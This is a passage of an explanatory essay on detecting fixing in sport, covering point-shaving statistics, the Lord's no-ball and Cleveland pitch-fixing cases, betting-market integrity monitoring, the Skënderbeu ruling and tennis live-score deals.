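Wolfers treated the pattern as very unlikely in honest games, which made the fraction large. If honest games produce the pattern about as often as fixed ones, the fraction is close to 1 and the pattern is only weak evidence of fixing. The same problem arises with AI benchmarks, where a model may do better on old questions because it has seen them or because they are easier.

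The critics' findings don't rule out some point shaving by strong favorites, even though Gregory's simulated gap was statistically indistinguishable from the real one. Wolfers had been fairly careful in his original paper, calling his evidence "prima facie" and acknowledging the limits of the symmetry test.

### What halftime and betting records add

Berkowitz and colleagues used the new spreads that sportsbooks offer at halftime to separate tactics from shaving. Bettors can anticipate that a team with a big lead will slow down, but they shouldn't anticipate a secret fix. Among 2,842 strong favorites that were ahead at halftime but hadn't yet covered the original spread, the halftime spreads implied a win without covering in 50.91% of games, and that result occurred in 50.07%.

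Among 990 strong favorites that had already matched or beaten the full-game spread by halftime, about 14% finished below it, though bettors expected none to. At the same time, 28% finished with at least double the spread, compared with an expected 10.5%. Both results are less surprising than they look, because a halftime spread is a single predicted margin and actual results scatter on both sides of it.

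Of the 930 teams in this group that did worse in the second half than in the first, 610 still outscored their opponents after the break and 265 were outscored. The study takes this as a sign that teams were protecting a lead. That seems right for most of them, but the test could only have detected shaving if a majority of teams did it, so it couldn't have ruled out shaving by 6%.

Checking individual teams is somewhat more useful. In any season, no team had more than two games in which it was covering the spread at halftime but won by less than the spread. Arizona State's players fixed four games in 1993–94, so a team involved in a long-running fix might have stood out, but a team that fixed one or two games wouldn't have.

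Paul and Weinbach (2011) looked at how people bet. They reasoned that if people who knew about the bribes were betting against the bribed favorites, an unusual share of bets should be on the underdogs. Borghesi's review of the debate, *A case study in sports law analytics* (2015), says they found nothing unusual.

Paul and Weinbach's evidence also challenges the third step, but only weakly, because they had the number of bets on each side and not the amount of money. Diemer's *Comment on "Investigating Allegations of Pointshaving in NCAA Basketball"* objects that they neglected a fixer's incentive to avoid detection. A fixer has reason to tell as few people as possible, so a fix may show up as one or two very large bets among thousands of small ones. The ring charged in 2026 bet at least $424,000 on one Buffalo game. Split among a handful of "straw" bettors, that sum would hardly change the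 percentage of bets on either side.

### The two-peaked distribution

*Failing to Cover* (2013), an earlier study by Diemer and Leeds, came closest to reviving the case for corruption. It compared the whole distribution of results in games with large spreads with the distribution in games with smaller ones. For heavy favorites, the distribution had two peaks, one on each side of the result expected without corruption. That would fit favorites being paid to win by too little and underdogs being paid to lose by too much. The two kinds of fix would cancel out in the average, which might explain why other studies had found nothing wrong with it.

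The double peak disappeared in the NCAA's postseason tournament, where players have more to lose and more people are watching. Diemer and Leeds thought this was consistent with players being less willing to shave points there. However, there are also far fewer tournament games, so a second peak would be harder to detect.

Nine years later, Diemer and Leeds favored an innocent explanation. They examined 26,739 NBA games from 1993 to 2019, including 984 with a spread of at least 14 points. Heavy favorites again won by too little too often, and heavy underdogs also lost by too much too often. Like Borghesi, they doubted that well-paid professionals would shave points on this scale. They suggested that an underdog with no hope of winning may aim for a "moral victory" by beating the spread. The risks it takes to close the gap sometimes work and sometimes make the defeat worse.

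Their study doesn't test whether players care about the spread. An underdog that takes risks late because it still hopes to win would produce the same two kinds of result, even if its players ignored the spread. The evidence for two peaks also depends on the cutoff: lowering it from 14 points to 10 left only one. The idea that researchers should look at underdogs as well as favorites still holds.

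### What the test would have made of the 2026 ring

In all 29 college games described in the January 2026 indictment, the fixers bet against an underdog. Wolfers assumed they would bet against the favorite, so under his test, a successful fix would have looked like evidence of honesty. For example, New Orleans, an underdog by about 33 points, lost to Vanderbilt by 44. The favorite's margin was between one and two times the spread, the range in which Wolfers found too few games. Fixes like this one add games to that range, so they could even hide shaving by favorites elsewhere.

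The test would also miss first-half fixes, because it uses only the final score. In 16 of the 29 games, the ring bet only on the first half. Eastern Michigan's comeback against Wright State, for example, would look like an ordinary upset in the final score.

A test for this kind of ring would look for underdogs that were further behind at halftime than expected. It might have a cleaner baseline than Wolfers's test, because teams mostly use the tactics that distort final margins after halftime. Gregory found that halftime leads were distributed almost symmetrically in games from 2003 to 2008, so there was no obvious sign of widespread first-half fixing in those years. But those games predate the recent spread of legal sports betting in the United States.

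In October 2025, after the arrests in the professional basketball cases, Heston said that the 2010 findings still mattered and that costly policy changes would be unwarranted, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Past Study on Point Shaving Gives Context to FBI Gambling Probe* (2025). The first claim is fair, because the study shows that odd scores among favorites are poor evidence of corruption. The second doesn't follow, because an innocent explanation for those scores can't show how much fixing goes on among underdogs or in first halves.

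Even a ring of players on strong favorites could easily have gone undetected in the scores. The college games in the indictment fall within two seasons, which would include about 1,500 games with a strong favorite, going by the numbers in Berkowitz and colleagues. If players on strong favorites had shaved points in all 29 fixed games, the gap between the two ranges would have grown by about 1.9 percentage points, by Wolfers's arithmetic. In a sample of 1,500 games, the gap would typically vary by about 2.3 percentage points through chance alone.

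## Fixing one moment of a match: the Lord's no-balls and the Cleveland pitches

Spot-fixing usually leaves no trace in the final score, while point shaving can leave a faint one. At Lord's cricket ground in August 2010, two Pakistani bowlers deliberately bowled three illegal deliveries in a match that their team lost heavily. Fifteen years later, US prosecutors charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians baseball team, with rigging individual pitches for gamblers to bet on. On December 7, 2026, a Brooklyn jury convicted Clase on all four counts. It convicted Ortiz on one count and acquitted him on three.

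### What the players had to sell

When a cricket bowler delivers the ball, some part of the front foot must land behind one line, and the back foot must land inside another line at the side. *Salman Butt v. ICC* (2013), a decision of the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), sets out this rule. If the umpire isn't satisfied that both feet landed correctly, the delivery is a "no-ball", so the batting team gets a run and the bowler has to bowl again. Bowlers often overstep the front line by accident.

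Mazhar Majeed, an agent from south London, promised a customer that Mohammad Asif and Mohammad Amir would bowl three no-balls at specific points in the match between England and Pakistan, and they did. A tribunal of the International Cricket Council (ICC), the sport's governing body, later found that Asif had bowled one and Amir two, and that Pakistan's captain, Salman Butt, was party to the plan, as The Express Tribune reported.

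In baseball, a pitch outside the strike zone counts as a "ball" if the batter doesn't swing, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. US bookmakers take bets on whether a pitch will be a ball or a strike, on whether it will be faster or slower than a given speed, and on both together. On May 17, 2025, a group of bettors won about $10,000 by betting that a pitch from Clase would miss the strike zone and travel slower than 97.95 miles per hour, according to *Down And Dirty* (Dorson, 2025).

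Clase was one of the best relievers in baseball, the pitchers who come on late in a game. Prosecutors say he began tipping off gamblers in 2023, after a longtime friend from the Dominican Republic moved in with him. The friend passed the tips to other bettors, according to News 12 Westchester's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026). In the indictment's first example, from May 2023, the bettors won about $27,000 on a pitch that Clase had promised to throw faster than 94.95 miles per hour.

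Later Clase usually promised a slow pitch outside the strike zone. Baseball bans players from using phones during games, but prosecutors say he texted and called bettors, sometimes minutes before he went in to pitch. Shortly before the winning bets of May 17, he allegedly texted to ask if one of them was ready, and the bettor replied, "but of course".

Both schemes relied on a senior player to bring in a junior one. The judge in the cricket case called Majeed and Butt the "architects" who recruited the two bowlers, one of them an 18-year-old whose captain was Butt. Prosecutors say Clase recruited Ortiz, a starting pitcher early in his career, in June 2025. The bettors allegedly agreed to pay Ortiz $5,000 for throwing a ball on June 15 and $7,000 for another on June 27, and to pay Clase the same amounts for arranging the pitches.

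### Why one moment is cheap

A no-ball gives the batting team one run. At Lord's, England scored 446 runs in its only turn at bat, 225 more than Pakistan scored in two, so the three runs from the no-balls made no difference. One ball in baseball matters somewhat more, but the pitcher can still get the batter out.

A player gives up almost nothing on the field by fixing one pitch, which helps to explain why a star would take part. The college basketball ring looked for players with little other income, but Clase was on a five-year contract worth $20 million. Ortiz earned $782,600 in 2025, and the $12,000 he was allegedly promised is about 1.5% of that. Low pay therefore can't be the whole explanation. A player may also find it easier to excuse one bad pitch than a lost game.

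A bowler's control over the outcome depends on the event being fixed. In a later case, Mervyn Westfield had agreed to concede runs. In sentencing remarks published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, the judge contrasted his offense with the one at Lord's, where the bowlers controlled whether they bowled a no-ball. Conceding runs also requires a batter who can score them.

A ball in baseball falls somewhere in between, because the batter can spoil it by swinging. Prosecutors say Clase threw many of the rigged pitches into the dirt so that they would be called balls. On May 28, 2025, a Los Angeles Dodgers batter allegedly swung at one, which made it a strike and cost a bettor $4,000. Clase sent the bettor a GIF of a sad puppy, although he had done his job well by normal standards and Cleveland won the game 7–4.

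Live betting has greatly increased the number of moments worth fixing. The anti-corruption code quoted in an ICC tribunal decision states that phone and internet bets placed after a match has started have increased the potential for corruption. Pearson's *From the Mound to the Stand* puts live bets at more than half of US online bets in 2025.

Most AI benchmarks are harder to fix than a single no-ball or pitch, because a score usually averages over many questions. Corrupting one answer barely changes the score, so a developer who wants to cheat has to corrupt many. Bets on which model will lead a ranking are closer to spot-fixing, since a small change can decide them.

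### Why nobody notices

Suppose an honest pitcher throws a ball rather than a strike 40% of the time, and a bribed one always does. Seeing a ball then multiplies the odds of a fix by 1/0.4, or 2.5. If one pitch in 10,000 is fixed, seeing a ball raises the chance that this pitch is fixed to only about one in 4,000. Watching the pitch more closely doesn't help much, because honest pitchers also throw into the dirt, often on purpose, to tempt the batter into swinging.

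Cleveland's catcher, Bo Naylor, caught seven of the 18 Clase pitches at issue in the trial and testified that there was nothing unusual about them, according to Defector's *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything* (2026). Most of them fitted the team's plan for the batter, which was often "slider low and away". Naylor also had no reason to be suspicious. ABC News' *Ex-Cleveland Guardians catcher Bo Naylor testifies he didn't know gamblers bet* (2026) reported his testimony that before the case he hadn't known people could bet on individual pitches.

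A correct prediction makes an accident a much less likely explanation. If bowlers overstep once in every 100 deliveries, again an illustrative figure, the chance that three deliveries named in advance will all be no-balls by accident is one in a million. Betting records can provide the same kind of evidence, because a bet is a prediction with a recorded time and amount. In closing arguments, the prosecutor in Brooklyn said that tips from Clase and Ortiz had turned ordinary bettors into the "luckiest gamblers in the world", according to Associated Press' *Prosecutor says Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz made so-so gamblers great* (2026).

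### A newspaper sting and a betting alert

The buyer in the Lord's case was an undercover reporter for the *News of the World*, a British tabloid, who approached Majeed posing as a wealthy Indian businessman looking for players for a tournament. The paper secretly filmed Majeed accepting £150,000 in cash, according to The Independent's *Cricketers jailed for match-fixing*. Because his promise was also on film, the no-balls were proof of the fix.

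Majeed also boasted that he had been fixing matches for two and a half years and had seven of Pakistan's players working for him. He was trying to impress a buyer, and only three players were convicted in the criminal case. But his dealings with Butt began before Lord's. The CAS decision quotes a text from May 2010, during a tournament in the West Indies, in which Majeed asked Butt to confirm "once u spoken to him".

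Monitoring the betting market would probably not have caught this deal, because the reporter was not trying to win a bet. Monitoring did catch the Cleveland scheme, though late. A betting-integrity firm flagged unusual wagers on Ortiz's two pitches in June 2025. Major League Baseball (MLB) began an investigation in July and contacted federal law enforcement. Investigators then worked back to Clase's pitches from 2023, which had set off no publicly known alert at the time. According to prosecutors, bettors had won at least $400,000 on Clase's pitches and at least $60,000 on Ortiz's.

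The scheme may have nearly ended on its own. One bettor testified that he stopped getting inside information because of a separate scandal, Purdum (2026) reported in *Witness*. Ippei Mizuhara, the interpreter for the Dodgers star Shohei Ohtani, had stolen from Ohtani to bet with an illegal bookmaker, and the case brought more scrutiny of gambling in baseball. If the bettor was right about the reason, fear of getting caught was a deterrent for a while. By May 2025, prosecutors say, Clase was again texting bettors during games.

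### The trials

The ICC acted first in the cricket case. In February 2011 its tribunal banned Butt for ten years, with five suspended, Asif for seven, with two suspended, and Amir for five. The tribunal also found Butt guilty of failing to report an approach from Majeed, according to the ICC.

The criminal sentences followed in November. A London jury convicted Butt and Asif, while Amir and Majeed pleaded guilty. Dawn reported prison terms of 32 months for Majeed, 30 for Butt, 12 for Asif and six for Amir, who was by then 19. Majeed claimed that Butt had approached him to arrange the fix.

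Butt and Amir appealed against their sentences and lost. The Lord Chief Justice called the case "notorious and essentially simple". The court rejected the argument that the fixing was a matter for cricket's own disciplinary system, holding that taking bribes to arrange no-balls was also "criminal conduct of a very serious kind" (LCCSA, *Court of Appeal, Criminal Division*, 2011).

The Cleveland case was harder to prove because nobody had filmed the deal. Pearson, writing before the trial, expected prosecutors to need betting records, messages, cooperating witnesses and experts who could identify anomalies in the pitching. At the trial, several small-time gamblers testified that they had bet using inside information, which they said Clase had shared with three people close to him.

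Prosecutors said that in the messages, "roosters" was code for pitches and "killing chickens" for getting batters out. Clase's lawyers said that he and his friends were talking about cockfighting, which is legal in the Dominican Republic, and Naylor testified that he had heard clubhouse rumors of Clase's interest in it. Lawyers for the pitchers also told the jury that the case rested on a cooperator who had admitted deceiving other members of the alleged conspiracy and might never testify, according to Law360's *Feds' Prop Bet Case Based On Lies, MLB Pitchers Tell Jury*.

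Naylor testified for the defense, and his evidence about the pitches was useful to both men. He explained that catchers suggest each pitch and its target, and that even the best pitchers can't be sure of hitting that target. Under cross-examination he agreed that the pitcher has the final say and acknowledged often seeing Clase on his phone in the locker room. His testimony shows that the pitches could have been honest, but it is weak evidence that they were, because a competent fix would look the same from behind the plate.

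Ortiz had a stronger defense. His lawyer, Elizabeth Geddes, pointed out that none of the 20,000 exhibits showed him communicating with any of the bettors. The evidence about money may have been more damaging. According to the indictment, Clase sent Ortiz an audio message saying that anyone who asked about a transfer to the Dominican Republic should be told it was "payment for a horse", and Ortiz answered, "Okay, perfect."

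The jury deliberated from Wednesday to the following Monday and found Clase guilty of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, honest-services fraud, sports bribery and money laundering. Honest-services fraud means depriving an employer of one's honest work by taking bribes, and Pearson notes that prosecutors had mainly used it against corrupt officials. Ortiz threw the two pitches that exposed the scheme, but the jury acquitted him of conspiring to rig them and found him guilty only of the money-laundering conspiracy. An alert can therefore justify an investigation without being enough to convict the player of rigging.

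The jurors didn't have to rule on each pitch, as Defector observes, so the verdict doesn't settle which ones were crooked, either. MLB has not released the findings of its own investigation, and both players have been on unpaid leave. Clase faces up to 65 years in prison and Ortiz up to 20.

### Making a fixed pitch worth less

On November 10, 2025, the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment, MLB (2025) announced that its partner bookmakers would cap each bet on a single pitch at $200 and exclude these bets from parlays. These bookmakers account for more than 98% of the legal US market.

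MLB's reasoning was that most prop bets carry little risk because they depend on several events and several people. One player can decide a single pitch, often without affecting who wins. The limit leaves the pitch as easy to fix as before but makes the fix much less profitable. If a fixer places n bets of $200, each paying b dollars in winnings per dollar staked, and the fix works with probability q, then after a bribe of B dollars:

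Average profit = n × 200 × (q × b − (1 − q)) − B

If the bets pay even money (b = 1) and the fix works 90% of the time, each bet earns an average of $160. The alleged bribes for Ortiz's two pitches came to $24,000, or $12,000 a pitch, so a fixer would need 75 bets on one pitch to break even. Without the limit, a single bet of $15,000 would cover the $12,000 on average. Clase allegedly handed over $15,000 for betting on Ortiz's second pitch.

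A fixer could still split the money among several bettors and bookmakers. If each person could place one bet at each of ten bookmakers, 75 bets would take eight people. But every extra bettor wants a share and is another possible witness, and 75 maximum bets on the same pitch would look odd.

The ban on parlays closes a loophole in the betting limit. Without it, a fixer who had arranged several pitches could have combined them in one bet and avoided most of the limit's effect. A $200 parlay on four even-money bets wins $3,000 if all four succeed, compared with $200 for a single bet. Dorson counts 16 parlays involving Clase's pitches in the indictment.

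There seems to be no published evidence yet on whether the limit has reduced fixing. Such evidence will be hard to get because fixers work in secret and smaller bets are harder to notice. A fall in alerts could mean that players have stopped selling pitches or that bettors have become more careful.

The limit also applies only to the legal market. A lawyer quoted in the ABA Journal called it "a step in the right direction" but compared it to Prohibition, since motivated people would still find a way to bet. Dawn's account of the Lord's case refers to "shadowy South Asian betting rings", and an agreement between MLB and licensed US bookmakers would not bind such businesses.

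### Should bookmakers offer these bets at all?

Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, welcomed the limit and urged other leagues to copy it. He had already pressed for action against such bets that summer, and the state's gambling regulator was drafting rules to restrict prop bets "completely controlled by one player", according to Legal Sports Report's *MLB Caps Individual Pitch Betting After Indictments*.

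Defector's Kathryn Xu argues that the convictions don't address the underlying problem, which is that the spread of prop betting has left fans unsure whether what they are watching is real. Most of the charges concerned fraud against sportsbooks, so she considers the verdict a victory for the sportsbooks that did little for spectators.

The betting industry draws the opposite conclusion. Maloney, giving the industry's side in Fortune (2025), said the charges, penalties and new limits showed "the market is really working as intended". FanDuel's president, Christian Genetski, likewise described a regulated market that "roots out abuses". Licensed bookmakers keep records of who bet and how much, while illegal bookmakers have no reason to share theirs with investigators.

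The Cleveland case only partly supports the view that the legal market works as intended. The records exposed the scheme within weeks of Ortiz's alleged involvement, but by then bettors had been winning on Clase's pitches for about two years, using bets that the same market offered.

The industry has a stronger argument when it warns, as supporters of legal betting often do, that a ban would push some customers to illegal bookmakers. It is unclear how many would switch just to bet on one pitch. Ohio's approach would at least limit the harm if a ban turned out to be a mistake, because bettors would lose only the bets that one player can decide alone. They could still bet on a pitcher's total strikeouts, which depend on many batters over several innings.

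## Watching the betting market: fraud alerts in football and tennis

The case against the Cleveland pitchers began when a firm noticed odd bets. Football (soccer) and tennis have relied on this kind of surveillance for years. An integrity monitor is a company or body that watches betting markets for signs of fixing. Wolfers had only final scores and point spreads, but a monitor can follow the odds during a match, and often the amounts people stake.

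Andreas Krannich of Sportradar, a Swiss sports data company that runs a large monitoring service, told Front Office Sports that "the bets don't lie." A third-division basketball team can play badly for one quarter without arousing suspicion, unless someone has bet a five-figure sum that it would. But people also bet large sums for innocent reasons, and fixing is so rare that even a fairly accurate alert system will mostly flag honest matches.

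### How a monitor spots a suspicious match

The monitor first needs to know what the odds would be if everyone were playing honestly. *Using statistics to detect match fixing in sport* (Forrest and McHale, 2019) describes computer models that forecast the result during the match. The monitor compares these forecasts with the odds on betting sites around the world. When the two diverge, analysts investigate and judge how likely it is that someone fixed the match.

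Suppose two football teams would normally score 2.4 goals between them in 90 minutes, and the score is 0–0 after an hour. At a steady rate, the last 30 minutes should bring 0.8 goals on average. If goals come at random, the chance of at least two more is:

P(two or more goals) = 1 − e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.19

Fair odds would return about $5.20 for every dollar staked. If bookmakers offer only $2.50, their price implies a chance of about 40%, or slightly less after allowing for their profit margin. Bookmakers cut the odds on an outcome when a lot of money is bet on it, so the lower price may reflect bets from people who know that the defenders have agreed to let in goals. It may also reflect information missing from the model, such as a limping goalkeeper.

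Odds alone can miss a fix, because in a busy market a fixer's money may be too small a share of the total to move them. *Integrity at Stake* (Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Ötting and colleagues, who found that adding the amounts staked could improve detection for this reason. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action 2025* (2026) gives an example involving bets on corner kicks. The match odds stayed steady, but accounts that rarely bet on corners suddenly staked similar, unusually large amounts at around the same time. The company's software flagged the pattern, and its analysts judged the betting suspicious.

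Winkelmann and colleagues tried to work out how much betting is normal at each moment of a match. A large European bookmaker gave them records of 1,097 matches from three seasons of Serie B, Italy's second division, which had suffered fixing scandals in 2011–12 and 2015. They assume the market has an underlying level of activity that carries over from one minute to the next, then adjust for things that attract bets, such as the score, the time left and the quality of each team's chances. A minute with far more money than the model predicts is a candidate for investigation.

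Suspicious betting is hard to spot because betting volume is so uneven. The largest sum staked on one team in a single minute was more than 200 times the average. Goals, especially surprising ones, also set off bursts of honest betting. A burst just before a goal is more suspicious, because related research found that neither bookmakers nor bettors normally see goals coming. Winkelmann and colleagues call their method a proof of concept and note that researchers across the field have few proven cases of match-fixing to test their models on.

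Live betting featured in 77% of the football matches Sportradar considered suspicious in 2025, and 71% of the suspect activity in those matches came in the first half. This doesn't fit the suggestion that a fixer might wait until late in a match to bet on an unlikely result, when the odds are longest. Fixers may be in a hurry, or early bets may be easier to spot.

### What the annual figures measure

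Sportradar counted 1,116 suspicious matches in 2025 across 12 sports and 94 countries, including 618 in football and 233 in basketball. The number in cricket more than tripled to 59, and 91% of those cases involved spot-fixing, often by only one or two players.

Sportradar presents the recent fall in the rate of suspicious matches as good news. For 2023 it reported one suspicious match in every 467, from about 850,000 monitored events, according to Front Office Sports' *Match Fixing Hasn’t Slowed. What’s New*. For 2024 it initially reported 1,108 suspicious matches, or one in 615, according to Front Office Sports' *Sports Betting Is Growing, but Match-Fixing Continues to Drop*. It has since revised the 2024 figures to 1,128 matches, or one in 608. For 2025 it reports one in 709.

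These rates don't fit the totals. Multiplying the number of suspicious matches by the published rate should give the number of matches monitored, but it gives a much smaller number each year:

| Year | Suspicious matches | Published rate | Matches implied by the rate | Events Sportradar reported monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,329 | 1 in 467 | about 621,000 | about 850,000 |
| 2024 (revised) | 1,128 | 1 in 608 | about 686,000 | more than 850,000 |
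| 2025 | 1,116 | 1 in 709 | about 791,000 | more than 1,000,000 |

The figure of a million events comes from Sportradar's press release, *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the rate leaves out some of the events, since Sportradar cautions in its annual report that it doesn't monitor every sport or competition in the same way.

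Between 2024 and 2025, the number of suspicious matches fell by 1%, while the total number of matches, calculated from the reported rate, rose by about 15%. The rate therefore fell almost entirely because more matches were counted. If many of the added matches were ones that hardly anybody bets on, the rate could have fallen without any change in fixers' behavior.

The number of suspicious matches that Sportradar identified with the help of AI rose from 436 to 682 in a year, and the company attributes part of the increase in cricket to better software. The annual count shows where monitors are finding suspicious matches, but it can't show how much fixing there is, because detection has changed too.

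### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 0.2% of matches are fixed. A detection system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These numbers are only illustrative, but the system sounds good. Out of 100,000 matches, 200 are fixed and the system flags 180 of them. It also flags 998 of the 99,800 clean matches. The chance that a flagged match is really fixed is therefore:

P(fixed, given a flag) = 180 / (180 + 998) ≈ 15%

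About 85% of the flags implicate innocent people, because clean matches outnumber fixed ones by 499 to one and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. For nine out of ten flags to be right, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 5,000 clean matches, or about 20 in total.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If analysts pass on 90% of the flagged matches that were really fixed and only 2% of the false alarms, they are left with 162 real fixes and 20 false alarms, so 89% of the remaining cases are genuine. However, the two steps together miss 38 of the 200 fixes.

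Sportradar has analysts review every alert before anyone acts on it. Its published list contains only about 0.14% of the matches it counts, so the list can't include as many as 1% of clean matches. The 1% in the example is better read as the share of clean matches that the computer flags before analysts review them.

The second check helps only if the analysts have information that the computer lacks. If they look at the same odds and reason in the same way, they will tend to repeat its mistakes. But they might find that a star player was ill, that a team already sure of its league position rested its best players, or that the bets came from new accounts in one town. Proving who arranged a fix usually takes investigators with access to phones, bank records and witnesses.

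An alert's reliability also depends on the competition. If 2% of matches in a minor competition are fixed, about 65% of the same system's alerts are correct. Repeated alerts about one club are stronger evidence than a single alert. With a 1% error rate, a club that plays 40 honest matches has less than a 1% chance of three or more false alarms. But this assumes that the errors are independent, and a club with unusually excitable supporters might set off false alarms repeatedly.

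The 90% is the hardest number to estimate. The statistician David Lucy explains the problem in a related setting in *Why don't statistics reveal when sports matches have been fixed?* (2016). To judge how strongly a defeat points to a fix, one needs to know how often players who try to lose succeed. Nobody has good data on that, because researchers can't run the experiment. Monitors have much the same problem, because they can't count the fixes they missed.

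A badly built model can also make an honest event look extremely unlikely. Researchers writing in The Conversation trained a model on professional basketball games from 2004 to 2020 and used it to look for anomalies in the 2022 playoffs. They were only testing their method and did not suspect a fix. The model put the chance of Phoenix and Dallas meeting in their conference semifinals at 0.0000064, or about one in 156,000. If the two semifinal pairings were drawn at random from the conference's 15 teams, the chance would be about one in 52, so the model was probably flawed.

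In 2023 Sportradar said it had flagged more than 8,000 matches without a single false positive, according to Front Office Sports. That claim is hard to accept at face value, because counting false positives requires showing that a flagged match was honest, which is rarely possible. By the end of 2025, Sportradar had contributed to just over 1,000 sanctions in its history. Since one fix can lead to several sanctions, most of the flags remain unconfirmed. This doesn't refute the claim, because a flagged match that leads to no sanction may well have been fixed.

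### Skënderbeu and the Court of Arbitration for Sport

Sports bodies long needed a confession, a recording or similar evidence to punish a fixer. That changed in 2016, when UEFA, which governs European football, excluded the Albanian club Skënderbeu from the Champions League based mainly on evidence from the betting market. The club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) and lost.

UEFA's rules required the case against the club to be proved to the judges' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the criminal standard of "beyond reasonable doubt". The standard has no agreed percentage, but a single raw alert with a 15% chance of being right would clearly fall short. The case therefore depended on how far the judges could trust the monitors' interpretation of the bets.

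To answer that, the judges relied on two University of Liverpool academics, David Forrest and Ian McHale. Sportradar and UEFA had asked the pair in 2015 to evaluate the monitoring system used in football, according to *Anti-Match Fixing*, which the university wrote to show the impact of its research. UEFA concluded from their report that betting analysis was reliable enough to defend in court. The CAS panel agreed, saying it "adheres to the unrebutted findings of Profs. Forrest and McHale".

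The judges had unrebutted expert evidence that the system worked, so their decision is better evidence that betting analysis can win a case than that it is always right. The evaluation was independent in that outside academics carried it out, but both organizations that requested it stood to benefit from a favorable answer. AI developers create the same difficulty when they pay the people who evaluate their models. This doesn't mean that Forrest and McHale were wrong, but a second evaluation by someone with no link to the monitor would be worth having.

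UEFA can exclude a club from a competition as an administrative measure and then open disciplinary proceedings. It did both with Skënderbeu, excluding the club in 2016 and later suspending it from European competitions for ten years. CAS upheld the suspension in July 2019.

Albania's football association also imposed its own sanctions on the club, but the Court of Arbitration for Sport set them aside because the association's rules gave it no proper legal basis for them. The judges stressed that they did not doubt the evidence, and called the betting reports a valuable tool for detecting and punishing fixing.

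Skënderbeu then challenged its ten-year suspension in Switzerland's highest court, which rejected the challenge on March 16, 2020. UEFA announced that the court had confirmed its detection system as "credible and reliable". Football Legal's *KS Skënderbeu Case* (2020) gives a narrower account, in which the club lost because it couldn't show that CAS had violated its procedural rights. The narrower account seems a better guide to how far the ruling supports the detection system, because Swiss courts normally review arbitration decisions for serious legal and procedural faults and don't reweigh the evidence.

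In a later case, CAS had evidence from both the betting and the match itself. FIFA, football's world governing body, had banned the referee Joseph Lamptey for life over glaringly bad decisions in a World Cup qualifier between South Africa and Senegal. McHale testified about the movements in the odds, and CAS upheld the ban. FIFA had the match replayed, which reversed the result, and Senegal qualified for the 2018 World Cup. This combination of evidence is more convincing than odds alone, because a referee's strange decision is unlikely to coincide by chance with a strange bet that depends on it.

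### How live scores made minor tennis matches worth fixing

Bookmakers can't take bets during a match unless they know the score almost immediately. That used to be a serious obstacle to live betting on small tennis tournaments, some of which have no spectators. In 2011 the International Tennis Federation (ITF), which runs the lowest level of professional tournaments, agreed to sell live scores to Sportradar, and it signed a further deal in 2015.

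After critical media coverage, tennis's governing bodies appointed a panel of three lawyers in 2016 to review the sport's integrity. The panel's report, *Independent Review of Integrity in Tennis* (Lewis, Wilkinson and Henzelin, 2018), concluded that the ITF's deals had opened tens of thousands of additional matches to betting. The ITF had earned considerable sums but hadn't looked carefully enough at the risks before signing.

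The players in these matches were unusually easy to tempt. Of roughly 14,000 nominal professionals, only the top 250 to 350 earned enough to break even. Some were already "tanking", or losing on purpose for reasons unrelated to betting, and a player who plans to lose anyway gives up nothing by selling the defeat. A stronger player could sell a set and still win the match. Because tennis is an individual sport, a fixer has to pay only one person.

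The number of alerts about suspicious tennis matches rose from three in 2012 to 240 in 2016, according to the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ. The number of matches open to betting grew much more slowly, from 40,000 in 2013 to 60,000 in 2016. Fixing did not necessarily increase as much as alerts did, because some of the rise in alerts probably reflects better reporting as the sport's investigators built closer relationships with bookmakers.

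The panel also surveyed players, which avoids relying on bets. According to the Racing Post's *Tennis match-fixing report highlights issues at lowest levels of sport*, more than 3,200 responded, and 464, about one in seven, said they had first-hand knowledge of match-fixing. As with the NCAA survey that Wolfers cited, the answers can't be converted into a number of fixed matches, but they are a strong sign that players at these levels saw fixing as part of the sport.

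Lewis and colleagues judged the problem "very significant" at the lower and middle levels of the sport, and one investigator called it a "tsunami" at some of the smaller events. They found no sign of a widespread problem at the top. They accepted that each of their sources had limits but noted that alerts, interviews, past cases and the survey all pointed to events with low prize money and few people watching.

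The panel's main recommendation was to stop supplying official live scores from the lowest tier, the tournaments with $15,000 in prize money. This was milder than its earlier draft, which RNZ described as calling for an end to the sale of scores at a wider range of minor events. The change would still have cost the ITF money that it partly spent on developing players, so the panel asked the other governing bodies to contribute more. Bookmakers might also have carried on with unofficial scores, perhaps sent by someone sitting at the court, so the panel wanted investigators to have the power to disrupt that kind of betting.

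Ending the supply of scores removes the bet, so unlike monitoring, it doesn't depend on catching the fixer or telling a poor performance from a bribed one. It therefore looks like the better option for matches with few spectators and little honest interest. Major League Baseball's limit on pitch bets is a milder version of the same idea.

The panel also criticized the Tennis Integrity Unit, which had investigated corruption in the sport since 2009, for being short of staff, making too little use of betting data and not hiring a betting analyst. When it started, the unit had failed to follow up on 45 matches that an earlier review had singled out. It had won 59 cases by December 2018, 23 of them in the eight months after the panel published its draft, so outside pressure may have helped.

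The governing bodies had already accepted the panel's draft recommendations in principle, according to the International Tennis Integrity Agency's *Independent Review Panel finalises route to combat betting-related corruption in professional tennis* (2018). The panel had called for a stronger unit under an independent supervisory board, and in 2021 the agency took over the work as a separate body. Sportradar still counted 78 suspicious tennis matches in 2025, about one in every 653 it monitored, up from 69 the year before.

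### When the monitor also supplies the bookmakers

The ITF deals put Sportradar in an awkward position, because it helped bookmakers take bets on minor tennis and also monitors matches for fixing. According to the law firm CMS, Sportradar also supplies bookmakers with live football data and betting services that let them take bets during matches.

Sportradar offers its basic monitoring free to every sports federation and league. In 2021 it charged for extras such as investigation support and detailed reports, according to its *Universal Fraud Detection System* (2021). Other parts of the business, whose main customers include bookmakers, presumably fund the free service.

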